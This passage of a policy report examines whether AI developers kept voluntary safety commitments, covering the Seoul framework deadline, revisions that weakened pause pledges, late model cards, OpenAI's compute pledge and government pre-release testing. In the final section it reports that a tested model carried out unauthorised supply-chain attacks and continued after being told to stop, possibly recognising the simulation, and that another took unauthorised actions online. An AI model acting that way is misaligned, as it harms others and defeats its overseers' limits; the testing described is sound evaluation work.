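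The objection to the wording is a little too strong, because the signatories also state that each of their companies is "committed to doing this", in a passage that Republic World quotes, and they accepted dates in December. The criticism that little in the accord is new is fair for the first two layers, which overlap with the internal testing that five of the six companies promised in 2023. It is less fair for the auditor, because the auditor, unlike an outside red-teamer who tests a model, is supposed to find out whether the company's own safeguards work, and the eight commitments included no such check.

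A bigger problem for the case for accountability is that outsiders can hold a company to a public promise only if they learn when it breaks it. The accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, PYMNTS reported. It is weaker here than the 2023 pledges, which at least obliged companies to report their safety evaluations. If an auditor found that a company had switched off its monitoring during training runs, the auditor, the internal team and the board committee would know, but the public and the Federal Trade Commission might not. A company that chose and paid its auditor might also influence what the auditor wrote.

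The accord's flexibility also has a drawback. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they would be revising the rules by which others judge them. They do know the technology better than most regulators do, and standards written in 2026 could be out of date within a year.

The Cato Institute concedes that nobody has settled who decides whether controls are "robust", what sanctions a company could face, or what happens when a new developer declines to join. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start", according to Duball. That is reasonable if audits and published results follow, and the document mentions the possibility of turning the four layers into law.

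### What would count as lasting compliance in 2027

A company reaches the milestone if it has its team, auditor, standards and first board review in place by 31 January 2027. Evidence that it keeps complying must come from the models it trains and releases after that date.

One workable test would cover every major model that a signatory releases between February and December 2027. Auditors would check whether each model's monitoring ran throughout training and after release, and whether the company fixed the problems found. They would apply the standards in force on 31 January all year, even if the companies had since adopted new ones. If the controls worked for about nine out of ten releases in the first few months, a similar rate in the middle and at the end of the year would show lasting compliance, and a fall to seven and then five would show decay. Six companies may not release enough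 major models for a difference of one or two to mean much, so the auditors' detailed findings would matter more than the percentages.

The most convincing single observation would be a company complying even though it hurt its business. For example, an auditor might find a fault in the controls just after a rival's launch, and the company might hold back its own model until it had fixed the fault. A company that had only been preparing for the January deadline would have little reason to delay a release in October.

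Even a steady record would not show that the accord was the cause, though running the same checks at Microsoft and Amazon would give a rough comparison. Outsiders will be unable to run the test unless the signatories publish their audit results or allow the auditors to do so.

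## The Seoul summit deadline of February 2025

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, a deadline that the White House pledges of 2023 had lacked. France held the next summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). The companies therefore had almost nine months, and outsiders could check whether each one had published a framework.

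### What the companies promised

Each framework had to address severe risks and set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. According to the full text, which AGORA holds, companies should also explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. They had to set out how they would keep risks below the thresholds and what they would do if a model reached one. In extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. It should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, according to a note to the text.

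Under its framework of December 2023, for example, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in several categories of risk, after accounting for safeguards. It could release only models rated medium or below, and could continue developing only those rated high or below. Anyone who knew a model's ratings could therefore tell what OpenAI had promised to do with it.

The Seoul commitments applied only to "frontier" models, meaning those at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones, so a company with weaker models could argue that it had nothing to assess. Companies could also withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. Neither exception is a good excuse for publishing nothing, because all sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework, whatever models they had.

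On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the UK government added Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI to its list of signatories (MLex, 2025). Magic already had a framework, but the other three had almost no time left to write one.

### When each framework appeared

| Period | Company | Framework published |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic | September 2023 |
| | OpenAI | December 2023 |
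| | Google DeepMind | May 2024 |
| Between the summits | Magic (joined in February 2025) | July 2024 |
| | Naver | Month uncertain |
| Around the deadline | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon | Early February 2025 |
| | xAI | February 2025, as a draft |
| | Nvidia (joined in February 2025) | By the end of March 2025 |
| No framework by December 2025 | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | |

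The first four dates in the table come from *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Some of the others are less certain. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, appears to be in order of publication, which puts Naver's framework between Magic's and Meta's. Among the documents that METR linked in March 2025, Cohere's file name includes "february-2025", and Amazon's appears to include 7 and 9 February. The xAI file has the date 20 February, though xAI may have posted an earlier version. An older copy of METR's list includes xAI's draft but still has Nvidia among the companies without a framework, so Nvidia probably published after the deadline.

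Seven of the twelve frameworks came out in the weeks around the deadline, compared with five in the seventeen months from September 2023 to January 2025. This fits an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which found that companies had announced over half of the frameworks in 2025.

Of the original sixteen signatories, three had a framework before the summit, so the other thirteen had to produce one to keep the promise. Seven of them did, six around the deadline. This is good evidence that a deadline gets about half of companies to publish.

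### The companies that did not publish

The later copy of METR's list names six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu. It treats IBM and Samsung separately. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight of the twenty signatories as having failed to keep the promise, which matches METR's six plus these two. Eight is the better count, because METR found that IBM had published no framework for severe risks and did not include Samsung's document among the twelve. But IBM and Samsung did respond to the deadline, while METR found no such response from the other six.

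In December 2025, METR still counted the same twelve companies with frameworks. Zhu's September 2026 collection also covers twelve developers, which suggests that none of the other eight had published one by then, although the collection could have missed a recent or obscure document.

Some of the companies had been enthusiastic at the start. In a statement that the UK government published on the day of the promise, Inflection co-founder Reid Hoffman said he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the French summit. Zhipu's chief executive spoke of a "crucial responsibility" to ensure safety. Mistral, a French company, missed the deadline set for the summit.

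All three Chinese signatories failed to publish, but so did five companies from other countries. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers very similar to the international ones. These included defining "realistic safety risk baselines". Signing them may have reduced the pressure on Chinese companies to do the same again for Paris, but a pledge to manage risks does not fulfil the international promise to publish.

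### What the frameworks contained

A company could meet the deadline with a document that left out much of what it had promised. In March 2025, METR recorded which common elements each of the twelve frameworks contained. Three of those elements were central to the Seoul promise:

- Nine frameworks had capability thresholds. Naver's, Cohere's and Nvidia's did not.
- Eight had conditions for halting the release of a model.
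- Seven had conditions for halting its development.

Only six companies had all three elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The first three had frameworks before anyone signed in Seoul, so METR found all three elements in three of the seven frameworks that came out around the deadline. METR credited a few companies with more elements in its December 2025 table, but the same six were still the only ones with all three.

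The weaker documents fell short in different ways. Cohere's dealt mainly with risks to its business customers, such as malware and discriminatory outputs, although the companies had promised frameworks for severe risks. xAI's draft described thresholds and procedures that "could be used", so it committed the company to very little.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies nine days after the summit opened. It found that ten, including Meta and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled all components of the promise. Since METR lists only six of the sixteen as having no framework, at least four of the ten must have published one that the Midas Project considered incomplete. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

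METR and the Midas Project came to different views of Meta partly because METR recorded whether a framework contained an element at all, while the Midas Project judged whether the company had delivered what it promised. Meta's framework says Meta will stop development if it can't reduce a critical risk, but it limits some security measures to what is "commercially practicable". A generous reader could count that as a commitment with a sensible limit, while a stricter one could say Meta had promised to do whatever suited its business.

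Stelling, Murray and colleagues made the most detailed assessment in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. For each company and criterion, they published a score, their reasons and the passages they relied on.

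The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median was low in all four areas, from 16% for identifying risks to 21% for reducing them. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

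The standard was much more demanding than anything the companies had signed, so these percentages don't measure how much of the Seoul promise each company kept. Nuclear operators have also had decades to develop their methods. But the difficulty of the standard doesn't fully explain the low scores, because a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

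Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The signatories had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, but Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition attached. A company and its critics could therefore disagree about whether the same test results required the company to stop, and neither would clearly be wrong.

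Stelling and colleagues scored only the documents, some of which had been revised by then, so the scores do not show exactly what companies had offered by the Paris summit. Later versions still have the basic problem. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

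### What later summits did with the promise

The Paris summit was the natural place for governments to ask the signatories that had missed the deadline for an explanation, but there is no sign that they did so publicly. Alexander Wilhelm (2025) wrote in *AI Policy Corner* that speakers concentrated on the benefits of AI, and thought this left the future of the commitments in doubt. The commitments formally remained in force, but checking them fell to organisations such as METR and the Midas Project, which could embarrass a company but had no power to make it comply.

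The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, does not appear to have included a formal review either, or set a new deadline for the companies that had missed the first. Without a new deadline, those companies risked little more by publishing nothing for another year.

Developers have instead signed new promises. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that in December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among those that agreed to the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI that followed a meeting with King Charles III. All five had signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks. A new pledge gives companies like these credit for signing again, but does nothing about the eight that still owed a document under the Seoul commitments. Legislators in California and the drafters of the European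 Union's code of practice did more to sustain the idea behind those commitments.

### How much the deadline changed

The deadline almost certainly affected when companies published their frameworks, since five companies finished theirs in the same few days before a summit in February 2025. Competition, customer demand and fear of regulation could all persuade a company to write a framework, but they would not explain why the five finished so close together.

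The promise's effect on how many companies eventually published is less clear. At the earlier pace of five frameworks in seventeen months, another seven would have taken about two years, which suggests a large effect if that pace would otherwise have continued. But AI models were improving quickly and governments were preparing laws on the subject, so companies such as Microsoft and Amazon might well have published later in 2025 anyway, and the promise may have sped them up by only a few months.

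What the companies had done before the summit gives some support to the view that Seoul had a larger effect. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post written when the companies signed, judged that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had done anything towards setting thresholds or deciding what to do when a model reached one. The other thirteen therefore had almost nothing in public when they signed. But a company can work on a policy for months before anyone outside hears of it, so dated internal drafts would help show how much Seoul changed. If Meta's staff had begun theirs in early 2024, the summit probably changed little at Meta beyond the publication date.

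Comparing signatories with other companies gives only weak evidence of the commitment's effect, because the companies that signed may already have been willing to publish a framework. All twelve developers that METR found with a framework in March 2025 had signed by then, which suggests the commitment helped, but Magic had published its framework seven months before the UK government listed it as a signatory.

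METR's count went from three frameworks before the summit to twelve by March 2025, then stayed at twelve for the rest of the year. This fits the simple model of a milestone, in which a company that misses the date gets little credit for publishing late. The count would also have levelled off if the remaining eight companies had never intended to publish. A second deadline would have helped separate the two explanations, because companies that had only lost their incentive should have started publishing as it approached.

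## How developers revised their safety frameworks after publishing them

By September 2026, seven of the twelve developers with published frameworks had issued at least one new version, and Anthropic had issued eight. Revision alone is not a sign of bad faith, because the technology changes quickly and developers had said they would revise their frameworks. OpenAI, for example, called its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a "living document." Whether commitments last depends on whether the new versions require more or less of the company than the old ones did.

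### How Zhu compared the versions

Zhu collected every public version of the twelve frameworks, along with each company's own account of what it had changed. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia had never issued a second version, so there was nothing to compare. The other seven developers had made nineteen revisions. Zhu traced twelve of these in the main analysis, leaving out Google DeepMind's first revision and six of Anthropic's.

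For each revision, Zhu listed every statement in the old text that committed the company to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu then looked for the passage on the same subject in the new text to see whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. Zhu counted commitments that appeared only in the new text as additions. Only material changes counted, not rewording.

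Microsoft promised in the 2025 version of its framework to hold an explicit discussion every six months of how the framework might need to improve. In the February 2026 version, it changed this to at least every twelve months, which Zhu coded as a weakening.

| New version | Commitments in the old version | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
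| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta 2, April 2026 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver 2.0, July 2026 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI, four revisions, February 2025 to June 2026 | 175 | 43 | 23 | 22 |
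| Total | 536 | 230 | 77 | 173 |

### Weaker old promises and many new ones

Zhu's main finding is that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened, removed or moved them. That implies 76 strengthenings, while the paper's breakdown by revision adds up to 77, but the difference is too small to matter.

The 75% figure covers only the commitments that developers materially changed. Across the twelve revisions, there were 536 commitments to begin with, counting a commitment once for each time its framework was revised. Developers weakened, removed or moved 43% of these, strengthened 14% and left the other 43% materially unchanged.

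It also leaves out the 173 new commitments. If each of these made a framework more demanding, developers made 250 changes in that direction and 230 in the other. But Meta added 57 commitments in one revision, and without Meta, the weakenings outnumber the strengthenings and additions combined by 219 to 180. The count of Naver's additions is also too high, because Zhu had to compare its new framework with an English summary of the old one.

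Developers loosened existing promises about three times as often as they tightened them, while also adding new ones. Neither count shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because both give every promise equal weight. Microsoft's less frequent discussion counts as much as the loss of a promise to stop training a dangerous model, and a new commitment might be only a statement that a company "may" do something. The loosening matters more for whether commitments last, because a company that promised outside testing in 2025 and dropped it in 2026 has not kept that promise, even if it added one about staff training.

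When developers cut back a commitment, they usually weakened it rather than removing it. In the eight revisions for which the company gave some explanation, developers weakened 148 commitments, removed 31 and moved eight elsewhere. They also added 151, so the documents became more extensive.

Three of the twelve revisions did not weaken a majority of the commitments they changed. Meta weakened 11 commitments and strengthened 13. In April 2026, Google DeepMind weakened 6 and strengthened 10, seven months after a revision that weakened most of the commitments it changed. In December 2025, xAI weakened one of the four it changed. The overall result does not depend on any one company, because the share stays between 67% and 78% whichever developer Zhu leaves out.

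The coding is less reliable than the precise percentages make it look. Zhu wrote the rules, settled the disputed cases and was the only human coder. Versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the first round of coding and most of the checking. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty items and put the share of weakenings at 77% and 78%, compared with 85% in Zhu's codes for the same sample. It is reassuring that weakenings are the majority in all three sets of codes, but models from one family may make the same mistakes. A second human coder would be particularly useful because Anthropic made the models and also wrote the policy with the most weakenings.

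One of the rules also raises the share of weakenings. When a company strengthened one part of a commitment and weakened another, Zhu counted the change as a weakening. Without these 54 changes, the share falls to about 70%.

A larger limitation is that Zhu compared only the text of the frameworks. A company could keep running the same tests after changing "will" to "may", or stop running them without changing its framework.

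### How much the companies announced

Zhu also checked whether readers could learn what had changed from a company's own account of a revision. Zhu could check only eight revisions, because xAI published no account of its four. Companies fully announced 36% of the material changes in these eight revisions. They mentioned the subject of another 34% but not the substance or direction of the change, and they did not mention the remaining 30%.

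Developers were vaguer about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. They left 70% of weakenings unannounced or only partly announced, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. They said nothing at all about 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. So they mentioned the subject of a loosened promise about as often as that of a tightened one, but were less likely to make clear how the promise had changed.

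When Microsoft lengthened the interval between discussions from six months to twelve, it called this "adjusting the update cadence", a phrase that does not show whether the discussions would become more or less frequent. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said its revision brought "stronger requirements" for reducing severe risks. That may be true of the requirements it had in mind, but Zhu found that the revision weakened 30 existing commitments and strengthened two. One weakened commitment was a promise to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to models for testing. Under the revision, OpenAI would do so only if it judged that a model warranted it, and it did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its list of changes.

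xAI gave no account of its changes, so readers had to compare the versions themselves. Stelling and colleagues examined the August 2025 revision and found that xAI had replaced "would" with "may" in several places and weakened its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In June 2026, xAI also replaced a numerical limit on dishonest answers in a test called MASK (less than half the time) with a general statement that it would decide whether each risk was acceptable.

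The least reliable part of the study is its distinction between vague announcements and silence. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the share of changes that companies had not mentioned at all fell from 53% to 30%. The share they had not fully announced fell only from 67% to 64%, and the finding about weakenings uses this steadier measure. That finding still depends on only 54 strengthenings, and changes within one revision are not independent of each other.

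Zhu considers two explanations for the gaps in companies' lists of changes. The first is that the people who write the lists may record only the changes they set out to make, but this gives no obvious reason why the gaps should favour the company. The second, decoupling, fits better, because a company that keeps up a formal policy for outsiders has a reason to advertise what it adds and say less about what it loosens. Zhu does not claim that anyone hid changes on purpose, since the people writing the lists may have been enthusiastic about the new parts.

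An auditor who works from the current text may judge the company against the weakened promise without knowing that a stronger one existed. A company can largely prevent this by publishing a marked-up copy of the old version. Anthropic has done so for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest revision, in which it removed its main promise to pause.

### Pause pledges before and after revision

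A pause pledge is a developer's promise to stop developing or deploying a model if it cannot keep the model's risk below a stated threshold. In July 2026, an expert panel judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated such pledges, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The wording of their frameworks shows that the four companies made quite different changes.

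| Revision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | "we commit to pause the scaling" | "act promptly to reduce interim risk" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | "we will pause training" until the required security is in place | will delay until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | no release above "medium" risk after safeguards | may "adjust" its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them |
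| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress speeds up "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | AI progress speeds up "from historical rates" |
| Meta, April 2026 | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic began to weaken the pledge well before version 3.0. From October 2024, two senior executives could approve temporary measures if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready. Zhu found no announcement of this change. In its list of changes, Anthropic said it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic could defend that description, because the temporary measures had to give the same level of assurance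 as the full ones, and a narrower promise to pause training remained until 2026.

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic removed its unconditional promise to pause and a promise to delete a model's weights in certain circumstances. The current version (2026) commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, which Anthropic will then match or exceed. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

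There is a large gap between these situations. Anthropic has not promised to pause if it is in a close race with even one careless rival, although it says it would strongly consider pausing. It gives this kind of race as its reason for changing the policy.

In exchange, Anthropic now has to publish a roadmap of safety goals, on which it will grade itself, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. The reports are closer to a continuing obligation than the old pledge was, because one is due at least twice a year whether or not a model is dangerous. But a report that finds serious risks does not oblige the company to stop anything.

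**OpenAI.** The April 2025 revision was less drastic than it looks, because it changed what the risk ratings measure. The old ratings took safeguards into account, while the new levels describe what a model can do before safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously ruled out anything above medium. But the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI releases a model with High capability. Under the old system, OpenAI might have rated the same model medium because of those safeguards and released it too.

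The new clause on competitors more clearly loosens the framework. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions restrict OpenAI, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. A series of such decisions by different companies could also lower standards a long way, even if each company stayed slightly more protective than the one it was responding to.

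**Google DeepMind.** The wording in the table comes from Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research. The revision dropped the example of doubling and the years for comparison, which leaves outsiders less to check. It also changed the condition from a model that "can or has been used" to speed up progress to one that "has been used". A model could cross the old threshold through its abilities alone, but the new wording seems to require that the acceleration has already happened. The company said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu adds that when Google DeepMind decides whether to deploy a model, it may now consider how much risk the model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

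Meta's 2026 change, like OpenAI's, is smaller than the headline wording suggests. The old framework already required Meta to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk. The new one allows release only after Meta has done so and has strong evidence that the safeguards withstand attack. Zhu coded the change as partly strengthening the framework, and Meta disclosed it openly. Meta was less open in early 2025, when it replaced its framework with a changed file under the same version number. The original covered models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones. Meta deleted "match or", so the framework no longer covered a model that only equalled them. This deletion may have mattered more than the 2026 change, because promises about high-risk models do not apply to models outside the framework.

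### The developers' reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. OpenAI's clause relies on a similar idea, that a careless rival raises the risk for everyone and so limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve.

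The argument has some force, but nothing in it was new in 2026. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when it made the pledge without conditions, and its current policy says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". In February 2026, the company said that the outlook had changed. It had always expected some later safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company, and had hoped that governments would help by the time it needed them, but the political climate had turned against regulation (Anthropic 2026). In a press statement quoted by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition". Anthropic appears to have been responding more to the greater difficulty it expected in keeping its pledge than to evidence that pausing doesn't work.

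Anthropic also argues from experience that it set its early thresholds badly. Once its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A pledge to stop at a threshold is hard to apply if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it.

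Uncertain thresholds are a reason to draw better ones, or to say in advance what the company will do when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic says that it applied the stronger safeguards in such cases. It is much harder to see why uncertainty about a model's biological knowledge should make a pause depend on what competitors are doing. Google DeepMind's revision also made a threshold harder to apply by removing a number from it.

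Anthropic also feared that the most demanding safeguards might be impossible. It quoted a RAND report's finding that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Promising to wait for such protection means promising to stop indefinitely, and Anthropic concluded that it could not honestly keep that promise alone. Changing the pledge openly was better than keeping it in name by defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, an option Anthropic rejected as contrary to the policy's spirit.

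### The critics' answer, tested against the dates

Critics say a pause pledge was meant for exactly these circumstances. They argue that a company doesn't need a promise to stop when stopping is easy, and that if it drops the promise when the promise starts to restrict it, the promise was never a constraint. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that after version 3.0 many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that safety promises from any AI company were worth very little.

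The dates only partly support the claim that Anthropic's policy was never a constraint. The policy did bind once, in May 2025, when the company applied its third level of safeguards to its newer models. Anthropic built filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and says it would not have developed them as far without the policy. However, this evidence is Anthropic's own, and the company describes the cost as reasonable.

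Even then, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level at about the time it took effect. Under the revision, dated 14 May 2025, the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The reasoning is plausible, and the company disclosed the change. But an outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic was correcting the standard or making it easier to meet just before it applied.

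Anthropic removed the full pledge in February 2026, before its models reached the levels at which it expected to be unable to put the safeguards in place. The pledge therefore never became binding. Removing it early is somewhat to Anthropic's credit, because the company warned everyone in advance rather than quietly breaking a promise during a crisis. But nobody will learn whether Anthropic would have paused if that had required a great sacrifice. The one time it complied, the burden was manageable, so its compliance is little evidence of how it would have acted under a heavier burden.

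Under the simple model of a single developer, Anthropic kept its promise while the benefits outweighed the disadvantages and withdrew it when it expected the disadvantages to grow. It received some criticism for withdrawing but was not fined. A developer could make withdrawal harder, for instance by promising that any loosened rule will apply only to models it starts training at least a year after the change. It could still correct a threshold it learned was wrong, but could not relax one to release a nearly finished model.

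OpenAI also revised its framework shortly before the rules began to matter. In April 2025, it reported that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks, even without safeguards. By June, its models were approaching High capability in biology. OpenAI may have been preparing sensibly for models it expected or clearing the way for their release, and the dates are consistent with either motive. The dates of Google DeepMind's and Meta's revisions can't indicate their motives unless we also know how close their models were to the old thresholds, which a comparison of texts can't show.

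The best test so far involves a promise that OpenAI left in place. If a model has Critical capability, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was then unreleased. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. Eleven days later, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. On 1 September, it classed Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). It then released the model with strengthened protections, which it describes in its *Safety overview*.

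OpenAI did not invoke its clause on competitors in either August announcement. But in 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and Zhu's collection contains nothing later than the 2025 version.

OpenAI continued some development of Astra, which on a strict reading broke its promise to halt. But it also set new security requirements and stopped whatever did not meet them, and a more generous reader could consider that close to what the clause was meant to achieve. The wording does not settle which reading is right, since the framework contained no Critical standard in 2025 and gives OpenAI's leadership the final decision on whether safeguards are good enough. A dated copy of the standard would show whether OpenAI wrote it before or after allowing work on Astra to continue.

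## What developers did at release and after incidents

Outsiders could compare OpenAI's handling of Astra with its framework because the company announced what it did and when. A few other promises can be checked the same way. Developers published some safety reports weeks late, and OpenAI apparently never gave safety research the large amount of computing power it had promised. But developers have kept giving a British government institute access to their models. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also repeatedly stopped work on their newest systems, in some cases when no promise clearly required it.

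### Safety reports at launch

Developers usually describe how they built and tested a new model in a *model card*, which some call a system card. Google had promised at the White House to publish its safety evaluations, and had promised in Seoul to disclose how outsiders such as government institutes took part in testing.

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch.

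The card did not mention outside testers. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" on 28 April but did not name the testers or state whether any government was involved, either in that version or in its technical reports up to June.

On 29 August, PauseAI's British branch released an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians from several parties called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", according to Fortune (2025). Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute only after releasing it.

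The late model card was not clearly a breach, because neither set of commitments set a deadline for reports on individual models. Google could also argue that the March version was experimental, and that it published the card on the day it released the "preview" version. But PauseAI describes the two versions as essentially the same, and people had been using the first for three weeks when the card came out. If calling a model "experimental" postpones the report, a company can decide for itself when the report is due.

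Google more clearly broke its promise to disclose its testers' role. The public learned about the British institute's part five months after the launch, through a journalist. None of this shows that Google skipped its own tests. If it finished them before release, as it said, its failure was in the reporting.

Fortune also reported that OpenAI had done something similar earlier in 2025, when it published the system card for its Deep Research model weeks after the launch. These cases are too old to show what developers do now. OpenAI has published a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, but judging the industry would require the launch date and the safety report date for every major model of that year.

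### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

In July 2023, the month of the first White House pledges, OpenAI promised to give a new "superalignment" team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured. The team was meant to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team into its broader research, according to a Bloomberg report that Goldman (2024) cites.

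A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received the promised resources, citing unnamed people familiar with its work. They said OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down requests for chips and that the team's budget never came close to 20%. According to OODA Loop's summary, a team member also said that leaders often refused even a fraction of the promised amount. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment.

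One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI had never made clear whether the team would get 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute when it made the pledge and 200 when it dissolved the team, the team should have had 20 units a year on the first reading, or 10% of the new total, and 5 units on the second, or 2.5%.

A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2% of compute, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. In the example, that share falls short on both readings. But if OpenAI's compute had grown fivefold, 5 units would have been only 1% of the total, and the company could have claimed that it kept the weaker version of its promise. The reports are persuasive that the team got far less than it expected, but less conclusive about how far OpenAI fell short of its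 pledge, because the company never fixed the terms.

According to these accounts, OpenAI failed to keep its commitment from the start. It got publicity, and probably some recruits, when it announced the team, but giving the team its chips would have meant taking them every month from people building products. Nobody outside the company could see how it divided the chips, and the public learned of the failure only because members of the team left and talked about it.

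### Access for the UK's AI Security Institute

Four developers promised at Bletchley Park to provide access to their models before release, but three of them had reportedly not done so five months later. Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 was another lapse.

By 2026 the institute was getting models early enough, and with few enough restrictions, to find serious problems. It tested GPT-6 Astra before the public release, with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs Astra kept attacking after the testers told it that anything not on their list was off limits. The institute cautioned that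 Astra might have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

The institute also tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards. On 4 August 2026, it reported that the model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. So two leading developers gave a government body unusually deep access, and it published findings that embarrassed both.

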